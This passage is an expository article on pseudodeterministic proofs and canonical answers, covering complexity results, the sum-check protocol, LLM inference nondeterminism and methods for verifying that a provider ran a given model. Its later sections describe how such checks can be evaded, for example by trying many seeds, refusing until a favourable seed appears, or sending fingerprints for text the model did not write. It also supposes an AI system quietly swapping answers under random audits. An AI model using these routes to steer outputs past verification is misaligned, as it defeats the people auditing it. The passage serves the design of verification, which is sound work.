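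The prover must be able to prove the value of each bit, whether it is 0 or 1. Suppose the canonical non-residue modulo 17 is 14, which is 01110 in binary, and the verifier can check proofs only for the 1s. It would then have to treat any bit without a proof as a 0. By withholding one of the three proofs, the prover could turn 01110 into 00110, 01010 or 01100. These are 6, 10 and 12, which are all non-residues, so checking that the final answer is a non-residue would not catch the change. Preventing this requires proofs that a bit is 0, which is why the theorem needs coAM and coNP as well as AM and NP.

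For some kinds of computation, every true "no" has a proof. One example is NL, the class of decision problems that a program can solve by guessing and checking with memory that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. A typical search problem of this kind is finding a path between two points in a network of one-way links. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the first of the shortest paths as the canonical answer. Because NL equals coNL, the absence of a shorter path has a proof that a program with so little memory can check, so the program can verify the length of the shortest path. It then moves to the first neighbour from which the remaining distance is one less, and repeats. The same idea gives a canonical answer for every search problem that such programs can solve.

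To show that its group of 300 mutual friends is the canonical one, the prover must show that no valid group comes earlier in the order. The general version of the search, in which the group size is part of the input, is NP-complete, and nobody knows how to give short proofs of such statements in general.

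## Problems whose answer no short proof can fix

A solver with enough computing power can always return the first satisfying assignment of a formula, so its output is unique. But unless a widely held belief about computation is false, no proof with a constant number of rounds can force an untrusted prover to return that assignment or any other canonical one. If the belief is true, a constant-round verifier must either let the prover choose between assignments for some formulas or reject some formulas that have solutions.

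### The first satisfying assignment

Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c).

With 1 for true, 0 for false and the variables in the order a, b, c, the satisfying assignments are 010, 011, 101 and 111. A verifier that only evaluates the formula accepts all four, which gives the prover 2 bits of selection freedom.

An honest solver can find the first one by fixing the variables in turn. It sets a = 0 and finds that the formula still has a solution. Setting b = 0 would make "a or b" false, so it sets b = 1. Then c = 0 works, and the solver returns 010. With n variables, the solver checks n times whether a formula has a solution. Nobody knows how to do this check in polynomial time, but a powerful solver can still do it, and every honest run gives the same assignment.

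To justify 010, a prover has to show that no satisfying assignment begins with 00. In general, for every 1 in its answer, it has to show that no solution has the same earlier values and a 0 in that position. For a formula with 1,000 variables, one such claim may cover 2^900 assignments. Each claim is a coNP statement, with no known short proof in general. *Beautiful Structures* (Hemaspaandra, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a computation that guesses every assignment on a separate path. Each path can check its own assignment, but the paths can't communicate, so none can tell whether another has found an earlier solution.

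The theorem below covers all possible choices of canonical assignment, since a different rule might choose one that has a short justification, as Lenstra's non-residue does.

### The polynomial hierarchy

The theorem relies on a belief about the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies yes-or-no questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Its first level contains NP, with questions of the form "Is there a short y that passes this test?", and coNP, with questions of the form "Does every short y pass this test?" The test must run in polynomial time.

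The second level allows one alternation. For example, the first satisfying assignment of a formula ends in 1 if there is a satisfying assignment y ending in 1 such that every z before y fails to satisfy the formula. Third-level questions have the form "there is a y such that for every z there is a w", or the same pattern starting with "for every". Answering a level-k question is like deciding whether a player can force a win in a k-move game.

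The hierarchy collapses to level k if every question with more alternations has an equivalent question at level k. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P. Most complexity theorists expect no collapse at any level, because a collapse would mean that long games of moves and replies are at most polynomially harder to analyse than games of some fixed length.

No one has proved that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy all differ. Some evidence comes from oracles, which are extra information that every program may consult. Hemaspaandra recounts that Baker and Selman found an oracle in 1979 that makes the second and third levels differ, and that work by Yao and Håstad in the 1980s used oracles to separate all the levels. Any proof of a collapse would have to use a method that fails when programs can consult such an oracle. But other oracles make P equal to NP, so this evidence cannot settle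 the question. Researchers believe the levels differ mainly because they have not found a way to remove an alternation in decades of work.

### From one message to a constant number of rounds

The first version of the theorem concerned verifiers that use no randomness. Hemaspaandra, Naik and colleagues (1996), in *Computing Solutions Uniquely Collapses the Polynomial Hierarchy*, asked whether an NP computation can pick out one satisfying assignment from a possibly exponential number or, in the terms used here, whether satisfiability has a psdNP proof. They showed that if it does, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.

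The same collapse follows from the weaker assumption that one-message proofs can single out an answer in every NP search problem with at most two answers per input. When some inputs have one answer and others have two, a prover can send one of two answers and conceal the other, and the verifier can't tell whether a second answer exists. If every input had exactly two, the verifier could demand both and output the smaller.

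Even limiting the prover to a little freedom looks impossible to guarantee in general. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra list results from the 1990s showing that the hierarchy also collapses to the second level if one-message proofs can always reduce k + 1 possible answers to k, for any fixed k. It collapses as well if they can reduce every NP search problem to at most n^γ answers on inputs of length n, for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 1/2, for example, an input of a million bits could have up to 1,000 acceptable answers, or about 10 bits of selection freedom.

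In 2017, Goldwasser and colleagues extended the theorem for a single canonical answer to verifiers that toss coins and interact with the prover for a constant number of rounds. If any NP-complete problem has a psdAM proof, then NP is contained in coNP/poly (a class defined below) and the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. The theorem covers the search for a group of mutual friends when the size of the group is part of the input.

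### The proof

Suppose satisfiability has a psdAM proof, and let s(φ) be its canonical assignment for a satisfiable formula φ. We will use this proof system to build short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable.

We first replace the verifier's coins with a fixed string. As with the 256-bit inputs earlier, enough repetition ensures that one coin string works for every formula of a given length. If φ is satisfiable, some message then makes the verifier output s(φ), and every other message makes it output s(φ) or ⊥. If φ is unsatisfiable, every message makes it output ⊥. A string that depends only on the input's length is called advice, and it has to exist, but we don't need a way to find it.

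The next step is a selector, which takes two formulas and picks a satisfiable one if there is one. Given φ and ψ, we rename variables so that they share none, and form the formula "φ or ψ". Its canonical assignment gives values to the variables of both and must satisfy at least one of the two formulas. The selector picks the one it satisfies, or the alphabetically first if it satisfies both. We put the two formulas in alphabetical order before combining them, so the choice doesn't depend on which one we call φ.

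For example, let φ be "a" and ψ be "b". The combined formula "a or b" has the solutions 01, 10 and 11. The selector picks "b" if the canonical solution is 01, and "a" otherwise. With an ordinary NP verifier, the prover could decide which formula is picked by sending 10 or 01. Canonical soundness removes this choice, so the prover can establish only one pick for each pair. If only one of the formulas is satisfiable, the selector always picks that one.

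Suppose every satisfiable formula of length n plays every other in a tournament, with the selector deciding each game. If there are m formulas, each loses (m − 1)/2 games on average, so some formula loses at least that many. We put this formula on a list, then set aside it and the formulas that beat it. At most (m − 1)/2 formulas remain, and we repeat the step with those until none are left. Each step more than halves the number of formulas, so the list has at most log₂(m + 1) entries. Since there are at most 2^n formulas of length n, the list has at most n entries.

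Every satisfiable formula of length n is now either on the list or beats at least one formula on it. Suppose there are only three such formulas, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. We list A and set aside A and C. Only B is left, so we list it too. C is not on the list, but it beats A.

An unsatisfiable formula, by contrast, loses to every formula on the list, which gives us the short proofs we wanted. To prove that φ is unsatisfiable, the prover sends one message for each listed formula, showing that the listed formula beats φ. The verifier, which has the list and the coin string as advice, checks these messages and checks that φ is not on the list. If φ is unsatisfiable, all the messages exist. If φ is satisfiable and not listed, it beats some listed formula, and no message can make the verifier declare that listed formula the winner.

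For formulas of 1,000 bits, at most 1,000 such messages are enough, even though there may be astronomically many satisfiable formulas. So unsatisfiability has short proofs that a polynomial-time verifier can check using advice. This puts satisfiability in coNP/poly, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, so all of NP is in coNP/poly.

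### Why the hierarchy would collapse

A third-level question can have the form "for every u, is there a v such that every w passes the test?" With the right advice, we can replace "every w passes" with "there is a proof that no w fails". This "there is" merges with the one in "there is a v", which removes one alternation.

We still need the advice, so we put "there is an advice string" at the front and add the condition that the string is correct. The advice is correct if every formula has either a satisfying assignment or a proof of unsatisfiability that the verifier accepts, but never both. Correctness can be stated using "for every" followed by "there is", so the whole question now has the form "there is, for every, there is". Any third-level question that starts with "for every" can therefore be rewritten as one that starts with "there is". Once the two forms coincide, further alternations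 add nothing, and the hierarchy stops at level three.

The 1996 theorem gives a collapse to the second level because its advice, the list of formulas with a satisfying assignment for each, is easier to check. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra explain that if false advice included an unsatisfiable formula, and φ were unsatisfiable too, the selector would have nothing to pick. The assignments let the verifier detect this. A false list can still give a wrong answer, but the selector always picks exactly one formula in each game. This argument no longer works as it stands when the advice includes a coin string, because a bad string might let the prover establish either of two winners, and there is no known short proof that a string is good.

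### P versus NP and faster satisfiability algorithms

The theorem shows that a certain kind of proof system would cause a collapse, but it does not prove that no such system exists. If P = NP, the verifier could find the first satisfying assignment without a prover, so an unconditional proof of impossibility would also prove P ≠ NP. That question was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in October that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI had just released brought it closer to an answer. He drew a similar conclusion about VP ≠ VNP in November, because arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

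The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the theorem, because the proof does not depend on how long 3-SAT takes. Nor do the new algorithms directly make a collapse more likely, since they still need far more than polynomial time. As Fortnow points out, they do not improve on known algorithms for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating those into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

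The theorem is about all formulas together, so it doesn't rule out canonical proofs for easier families. It also leaves open many problems that are probably not NP-complete. One example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has at least one and may have several. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a prover can prove that a particular one is canonical, and the answer is not known.

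### Proving the first assignment in many rounds

Goldwasser and colleagues note that a prover can use the sum-check protocol to show that an assignment comes first, given a polynomial number of rounds. The protocol lets a verifier confirm the sum of a polynomial over exponentially many inputs.

To use it, we turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "and" becomes multiplication, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The formula from before turns into

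P(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a + ac).

Adding up P over all eight assignments gives 4, the number of solutions. Claiming that no solution starts in a certain way means claiming that P adds up to zero over the assignments that start that way.

Suppose a dishonest prover wants the verifier to output 101 instead of 010. It has to claim that no solution has a = 0, and therefore that P(0, b, c) sums to 0 over the four settings of b and c. In fact P(0, b, c) = b, so the sum is 2. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

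The verifier asks for the sum over c as a polynomial in b. The true answer is 2b, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, which would expose the lie. So the prover sends 2b − 1, whose values there add up to 0. The verifier picks a random number, say 40, and substitutes it for b. The prover is now committed to claiming that P(0, 40, c) adds up to 79 over c = 0 and c = 1, when the true sum is 80.

Next, the verifier asks for P(0, 40, c) as a polynomial in c. The true answer is the constant 40, but 40 + 40 is not 79, so the prover sends 40 − c. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and calculates P(0, 40, 7) itself. It gets 40, while the prover's polynomial gives 33, so it rejects. This lie would have succeeded only if the second random number had been 0, which has probability 1/101.

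Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. With n variables and a prime p, the verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p, where d is the largest degree in any one variable. The verifier uses a p greater than 2^n, so a nonzero number of solutions cannot be a multiple of p and the chance of error is tiny.

As with the two straight lines earlier, a prover that knew the random numbers in advance could pass every check. The verifier must therefore receive each polynomial before revealing the next number, so the number of rounds grows with the number of variables. Because of this growth, the collapse theorem does not apply to the protocol. The prover can run the claims for different positions in parallel, so a long answer needs no more rounds than its longest claim.

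An honest prover has to add up P over as many as 2^n assignments. Goldwasser and colleagues note that polynomial memory (the class PSPACE) is enough, but the obvious method takes exponential time. Counting solutions also appears much harder than finding one. Fortnow cites Toda's theorem that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting solutions of NP problems. An AI system that is good at finding satisfying assignments may therefore be unable to act as the honest prover in this protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a prover with limited power that suffices for an ordinary proof also suffices for a canonical one.

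### Easier problems: randomized search and small memory

The obstacle is weaker if the verifier can find some answer without help. Even then, nobody has proved that every problem in search-BPP, where randomized polynomial-time programs can both find and check answers, has a psdAM proof. As a partial result, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that each of these problems has a one-message pseudodeterministic proof that works for infinitely many input lengths, with a subexponential-time verifier.

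The prover helps the verifier replace its random coins with a fixed list of strings. It sends the complete table of values of a particular function that small circuits can't compute, with evidence that the table is correct. An earlier theorem guarantees that suitable functions exist for infinitely many lengths. A construction by Nisan and Wigderson turns the table into a list of strings that the search program cannot distinguish from random ones. The verifier runs the search program on each string in order and outputs the first answer that passes the check. Because only one table is correct, a dishonest prover cannot steer the verifier to a different answer.

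Oliveira and Santhanam's method for primes needs no prover, but it applies only to properties that a fairly large share of strings have. The version with a prover covers every problem in search-BPP.

Nondeterministic logarithmic-space programs, which use very little memory, can give a canonical answer to every search problem they solve because, as the example of the first shortest path illustrated, they can verify by counting that a path does not exist. Suppose exactly 50 points are known to be reachable in at most 10 steps. A prover can list 50 different such points, with a path to each, and the verifier can conclude that the list is complete. If none of them is the target or links to it, the target cannot be reached in 11 steps or fewer. The same lists let the verifier count the points reachable in at most 11 steps, then 12, and so on. No comparable method is known for proving that a satisfying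 assignment does not exist.

Randomized programs with logarithmic memory may not need a prover. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that randomness does not let programs with logarithmic memory solve more decision problems. A deterministic program with logarithmic memory can therefore compute a pseudodeterministic program's canonical answer bit by bit, as in the BPP result.

### Unconditional results in communication complexity

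Communication complexity measures the number of bits that two parties exchange. In this setting, researchers can prove, without assuming anything about the polynomial hierarchy, that reaching a canonical answer requires many bits. In most of these results, both parties are honest, and the extra communication is needed only to reach the same answer every time.

Watson gives a short argument for a simpler setting, where we count only how many positions of a string an algorithm reads. In an example with 600-bit strings, the answer must be 1 if the left half is all 0s and the right half contains at least 100 more 1s than 0s, and 0 if the halves are swapped. On all other strings, either answer is valid.

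A randomized algorithm reads one random position in each half of the string. On strings where the answer matters, it finds a 1 with probability at least 2/3, and the half containing that 1 determines the answer.

Now suppose a pseudodeterministic algorithm reads at most 30 positions. Both answers are valid on the string of 600 zeros, but the algorithm must give one of them with probability at least 2/3. Suppose that answer is 1, and we change a random 0 in the left half to a 1. As long as more than 100 zeros remain there, the algorithm reads the changed position with probability below 0.3, so for some choice of position it still answers 1 with probability above 1/3. A pseudodeterministic algorithm can't give an answer with probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so this probability must still be at least 2/3. After 200 such changes the algorithm still answers 1, but the left half has 200 ones and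 the right half has none, so the only valid answer is 0. If the algorithm starts with 0, the same argument works in the right half.

*Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* proves such a gap for communication, building on a 2025 result by Dmitry Gavinsky. Each party holds n short blocks of bits, and each pair of corresponding blocks determines one hidden bit. The parties must decide whether at least two-thirds of the hidden bits are 1s or at most one-third are, and either answer is valid in between. Sampling a few blocks takes on the order of log n bits of communication, while any protocol with a canonical answer needs at least some fixed power of n, which is exponentially more. For the simpler gap Hamming distance problem, a lower bound proportional to n is only a conjecture, and the best proven bound is on the order of log log n.

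Watson's August 2026 paper strengthens this result by showing an exponential gap even for a problem that a randomized protocol can solve without ever giving a wrong answer. In an ordinary MA proof, the verifier may accept an unhelpful message with any probability when the claim is true. Watson also shows that requiring the acceptance probability to be at least 2/3 or at most 1/3 for every message can exponentially increase the resources the proof needs.

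Unlike in satisfiability, the parties in these communication problems cannot check an answer with little communication. Whether an exponential gap also exists when they can is still open, although researchers have proved one for algorithms measured by the number of input positions they read.

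## Rerunning the algorithm, comparing solvers and proving execution

The proofs so far show that an answer is canonical because of a property it has, such as being the first valid answer. A verifier can also start from an algorithm with a unique output and try to accept only what an honest run would produce. It can run the algorithm itself, if it has enough computing time; compare answers from several servers, if one of them is honest; or ask for a proof that the algorithm produced the answer, if the prover cannot exploit its control of the coins.

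### Running the algorithm again

A verifier that can run the algorithm every time, with coins that the prover cannot influence, does not need the prover. A verifier that can rerun it only sometimes can audit answers at random. Suppose an AI system answers thousands of questions, and the verifier later reruns the algorithm on a random 1% of them. A system that replaced the canonical answer in 500 cases would go undetected with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But a system that replaced only one answer would go undetected 99% of the time, so the verifier needs to rerun the algorithm for any answer that matters a great deal.

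Audits that rerun the algorithm rely on its unique output. If the algorithm errs with probability 2^−40, two honest runs differ with probability at most 2^−39, so a mismatch is strong evidence that the system departed from the algorithm. If the algorithm instead returns a random non-residue, honest runs nearly always differ, so a mismatch is not evidence of a departure. A pseudodeterministic algorithm therefore helps against a dishonest prover, provided that the verifier reruns it.

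### Comparing several servers

Gat and Goldwasser had volunteer computing in mind, where a project such as the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing (BOINC) sends pieces of a research computation to strangers' personal computers. Some of those computers may return false answers, and asking each one to prove its answer is not always easy. Gat and Goldwasser describe a simpler check, apparently used by BOINC, in which the project sends the same task to several computers and accepts the answer only if they all agree.

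Comparing servers' answers fails as a check if honest servers disagree. Two honest servers that each pick a random non-residue modulo 17 agree one time in eight, and for a 256-bit prime they almost never agree. If they run Lenstra's method instead, every honest server returns 6, so a dishonest server that returns 11 causes a rejection.

One honest server is enough to keep the probability of a non-canonical output to at most ε, the algorithm's error. The verifier can output a non-canonical answer only if every server returned it, and the honest server does this with probability at most ε. This holds even if all the other servers conspire and the verifier cannot check whether an answer is valid.

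The verifier gets an answer only if every server returns the same one. If all k servers are honest, they agree with probability at least 1 − kε. An error of 1/3 is too high, because five honest servers might all return the canonical answer only 13% of the time. Each server should therefore run the algorithm many times and return the most common output. One dishonest server can still block the answer by disagreeing. Accepting the majority answer would prevent this, but it would require most of the servers to be honest.

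In 2011, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed refereed delegation as a way around this. Two servers run the same program and commit to a record of its state after every step. If their answers differ, the verifier looks for the first step where the records differ, halving the range with each question, and then carries out that step itself to see which server is wrong. For a program with a trillion steps, this takes about 40 questions. As Solberg points out in *Sable* (2026), the method needs a deterministic computation and at least one honest server. A randomized program can qualify if the verifier gives both servers the same random bits.

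Copies of one AI system are not independent servers, because they may all make the same non-canonical choice without exchanging a message.

### Proving that a program produced the answer

With a single server, the verifier can ask for a proof of execution, which shows that a given program produces a given output on a given input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum posed this problem, known as delegation of computation, for deterministic programs. The prover should do little more work than running the program, and the verifier should need little more time than reading the input.

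Their method writes the computation as a circuit arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output layer. The sum-check protocol turns this into a claim about the previous layer, and this repeats until only a claim about the input remains. The verifier knows the input and checks that claim itself. The number of rounds grows with the number of layers, so the method works best for computations that split into many parallel parts.

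Goemans and colleagues describe a later protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum that needs only a constant number of rounds. It covers polynomial-time programs that use at most n^0.499 bits of memory on an input of length n, which is just under 1,000 bits for a million-bit input. The prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in time close to n.

For a deterministic program M that always finds a valid answer when there is one, a proof of execution gives canonical soundness, with s(x) = M(x) as the canonical answer. If the prover sends any other y, it has to prove the false statement M(x) = y, so it will almost certainly fail. For example, if M looks for the least non-residue modulo 17, a prover that sends 5 would have to prove that M passed over 3.

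3-SUM and linear programming each needed a special argument, but this approach does not need one for each problem. The prover only has to show that each step of the program follows from the one before. But an honest prover has to be able to carry out the computation, and no prover will finish if M goes through every group of 300 users in a social network.

### Who picks the coins

A proof of execution for a randomized program must also account for its random coins. If the proof shows only that A(x, r) = y for some string of coins r, the prover can choose r, and the verifier will accept any answer the program can ever give, however unlikely it is in an honest run.

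Suppose a pseudodeterministic algorithm tosses 1,000 coins and errs with probability 2^−40. Of the 2^1000 possible coin strings, up to 2^960 may lead to a non-canonical output. An honest run draws one of these less than once in a trillion times, but a dishonest prover needs only one and can search for it. If it can run the algorithm a million times a second, it will find one in about 13 days by trying strings at random. It can then truthfully prove that the algorithm, with those coins, produced the non-canonical output.

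The prover can often find a bad random string without searching. For x²y − xy, the polynomial method returns (3, 1) instead of (2, 1) if every random test uses y = 0, no matter how many tests there are. Similarly, if the verifier requires 400 runs and takes a vote, the prover can supply the same bad string 400 times.

"With high probability" describes coins that nobody has picked for their effect. There are two ways to restore it, or to do without it.

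In the first, the verifier tosses the coins r and sends them to the prover, which must then prove that A(x, r) = y for that r. The chance of a non-canonical output is now at most 2^−40 plus the error of the proof system. The verifier must fix the input before revealing the coins, since otherwise the prover could search for an input on which those coins give a non-canonical output.

When the verifier chooses the coins, they also fix the output of an ordinary randomized algorithm on any single attempt. But the prover can influence that output if it can refuse to answer and have the verifier try again with new coins. If the algorithm picks a random non-residue modulo 17, a prover that wants 11 can refuse until the coins lead to 11, which takes eight attempts on average. With a pseudodeterministic algorithm, almost every string of coins leads to the same answer, so refusing gains the prover very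 little. If the error probability is 2^−40, even a prover that refuses a million times has only about a one-in-a-million chance of having seen a string that leads to a different answer.

The second is to use an algorithm like Lenstra's, which gives the same output on every run, whoever picks the coins. An algorithm that sometimes stops with an error but never gives a different answer is also safe, because bad coins can only cause a rejection.

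### Why the same request can get different replies

The same questions arise in practice with language models. A model reads a text and computes a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A sampler picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness the sampler uses. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the procedure uses no randomness and should always give the same reply to the same text.

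In practice, rerunning a language model on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce its output, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply, after which 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

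The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in a sum can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the output may then be different.

Thinking Machines Lab found that results vary mainly because of how servers batch requests. A server processes requests from many users together, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. A common explanation had been that the parallel processors in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but the programs that run a model normally add numbers in a fixed order when they receive exactly the same inputs.

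The server's load therefore acts as a source of randomness, like an algorithm's coin flips. No reply came up more than 7.8% of the time, so two requests would give the same text at most 7.8% of the time, which is far from pseudodeterministic. A dishonest provider also controls how it batches requests. If it could use this to steer the model to any of the 80 replies, it would have about 6.3 bits of freedom in choosing the output without changing the model, the prompt or the temperature.

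Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing batch-invariant versions of the basic operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the server ran more slowly. A test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

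Later work has mostly tried to reduce this overhead. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the serving system SGLang brought it down from about 61.5% to about 34%. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could force a whole batch onto the slower operations and cut throughput by 56%. LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast operations, checks them with a computation of fixed shape, and rolls back if they differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape so that it can keep most of the standard operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant operations throughout the model with minimal overhead. *Vosti* (2026) formally verifies, under stated assumptions, that a serving system is deterministic for each request.

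These systems make honest servers consistent, which makes it possible to rerun a request and check whether the outputs match exactly, at least on the same hardware and software. They don't stop a provider from running a different model.

### Checking a model by recomputation

When the provider and the verifier use different hardware, their results differ slightly even if both are honest. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a check that tolerates these differences. The verifier needs the model's weights, the sampling settings and the random seed that the provider was supposed to use.

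The check, called Token-DiFR, uses the way that many serving systems sample. The sampler adds random noise g_i, multiplied by the temperature T, to the score ℓ_i of each token i, and then picks the token with the largest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i.

The seed determines all the noise. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's reply through its own copy of the model, which is faster than generating the reply because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. At each position, the verifier calculates the total for each candidate token and measures how far the total for the provider's token is below the largest.

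Suppose the verifier's three largest totals are 12.40, 12.37 and 7.10. The difference is 0 if the provider sent the first token, 0.03 if it sent the second, and 5.30 if it sent the third. Rounding could explain a difference of 0.03 but is very unlikely to explain one of 5.30. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values, averages the differences over many tokens, and compares the average with those of known honest runs.

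Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens from honest providers exactly matched the verifier's. The check could distinguish a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the real one within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 at a false-positive rate of 1%. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) Smaller changes, such as storing intermediate results at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

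In one of the hardest tests, the sampler picked at random between the two highest-ranked tokens 1% of the time and worked normally otherwise. For the largest model, the average difference did not reliably reveal the change when the honest runs came from several types of hardware. The check worked well again when it gave more weight to rare large differences. But it judges a batch of replies as a whole, so a provider that altered a few tokens in one important reply would be harder to catch.

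It matters who chooses the seed, for the same reason it matters who chooses the coins in a proof of execution. If the verifier sets the seed, using a different one is easy to detect, typically within 100 to 500 tokens. But a provider that can try many seeds and report the one it likes best will pass the check, because every token will match.

Some checks use fewer tokens but don't cover the sampler. In *TOPLOC*, the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the verifier compares it with its own calculation. The paper reports no false positives or false negatives in its tests for changes of model, prompt or precision, although Karvonen and colleagues say its threshold misses minor deviations such as quantization. Their own fingerprint method detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. But as they point out, a provider could write any text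 it wanted, run the correct model on that text and send the resulting fingerprints. These would match the verifier's calculation perfectly, even though the model didn't generate the text.

A customer who gets no cooperation from the provider can only compare statistics. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a test that compares replies from the service with replies from a reference copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a change) was 77.4% across a range of changes. The test checks only the distribution of replies, so the provider remains largely free to choose any individual reply.

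### Proving a model's run

All the recomputation methods require someone with the weights and enough compute to run the model. With a cryptographic proof of execution, the verifier needs neither. Solberg's system, Sable, builds on the sum-check protocol and proves that a particular model produced a particular reply, bit for bit.

Sable first replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. The client sends a random number, and a hash function combines it with the prompt, the settings and a commitment to the weights to produce the seed. The seed determines which token the sampler picks at each position. The proof also covers the rule for stopping, because otherwise a provider could cut a reply short and prove that the shorter text was genuine. Once the client has sent its number, only one reply can pass, except with an error probability that Solberg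 puts at 2^−103 for the interactive version of the proof.

A provider can still refuse to answer until the client's number leads to a reply the provider wants. This can be worthwhile because a language model at a positive temperature, unlike a pseudodeterministic algorithm, may give a different reply for almost every seed. A provider that wants a feature found in one reply out of 1,000 would need about 1,000 attempts. Solberg suggests counting refusals for each prompt, or revealing the number only after the provider has committed to answering. At temperature zero the number has no effect on the reply, so the provider gains nothing by refusing.

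For a model with 32 billion parameters and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof was 134.8 MiB, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. The whole-number version of the model gave the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, so a provider has to serve the whole-number version for the proof to apply. Each proof also leaks information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, so the system is limited to models whose weights are already public.

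Anthropic's FlashProve, from the same month, hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, it doesn't check sampling, and it accepts a reply the provider has cut short as a valid shorter reply. A provider that could stop a 1,000-token reply after any token would have 1,000 outputs to choose from, or about 10 bits of selection freedom.

The method in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead keeps the provider's normal software and checks only a random sample of the computation. In tests covering 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations, it never rejected a correctly computed block. At the default settings, however, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. In a 1,000-token reply, choosing between two options at each of 499 positions would give the provider 499 bits of choice. Song aims to catch providers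 that save money by running a cheaper model, and the guarantee explicitly excludes small changes made to the output after running the full computation.

Sampling also brings back the problem of who picks the coins, this time for the check. In an experiment with a small model, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) found that a provider able to redraw the random selection needed only about 12.5 milliseconds per redraw, because it did not have to rerun the model. Even if each selection had a 99.9% chance of exposing a false step, the provider would need only about 1,000 attempts, or 12.5 seconds, to get past the check. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and still wants a failure probability below 2^−40, so the chance of failure per attempt must be below about 2^−104. When at least half of the computation is bad, each sample misses it with probability at most 1/2, so about 104 samples are needed. Song uses 105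 in each of three groups. This guarantee covers the selection of samples, but not a provider that redraws its own contribution to the seed that generates the reply.

### A verified model can still choose the answer

Suppose one of these methods works perfectly, and a provider proves that a certain model at temperature zero replied "11" when asked for a quadratic non-residue modulo 17. The provider could not have substituted another number. But the proof shows only which model ran. The model's weights determined the answer, and a model with different weights could have answered 3 or 14.

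The proof is therefore useful to someone who trusts the model but distrusts the company that runs it. It shows someone who distrusts the model only that the model made this choice. A model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no randomness is deterministic, so the verifier could declare its reply the canonical answer whenever it is valid. But then the suspected model would be defining the canonical answer. Whoever words the prompt might also influence it, because asking for "a number that is not a square modulo 17" may produce a different reply.

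If the canonical answer is Lenstra's 6, the verifier instead needs the chain of square roots that leads to 6. It doesn't matter which model found the roots.

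## Signatures and public constants as two cases from cryptography

Cryptographers have met the same problem in widely used software. A common way of signing messages gives an honest signer exactly one signature per message, but a dishonest signer can issue many. For 26 years, anyone could check a set of official constants against the published rules without learning how their makers had chosen them.

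### A signer that always gives the same signature

A digital signature, made with a signer's private key, lets anyone with the matching public key check that the signer approved a message. One widely used method, ECDSA, works with the points (X, Y) of a curve such as Y² = X³ + aX + b modulo a prime. A rule for adding points combines any two into a third, and kG means the sum of k copies of a fixed point G. Computing kG is fast, but on a large curve nobody knows a feasible way to recover k from kG.

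Pornin (2013), in *RFC 6979*, sets out the signing procedure. The multiples of G repeat after a prime number q of steps. The private key is a number x from 1 to q − 1, and the public key is the point U = xG. To sign a message, the signer:

1. hashes the message to a number h modulo q;
2. picks a number k from 1 to q − 1;
3. takes r, the X-coordinate of kG, modulo q;
4. computes s = (h + xr)/k modulo q.

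The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier, which knows neither x nor k, computes the point

(h/s)G + (r/s)U

and accepts if its X-coordinate is r modulo q. Since U = xG, this point equals ((h + xr)/s)G, which is kG if the signer followed the procedure.

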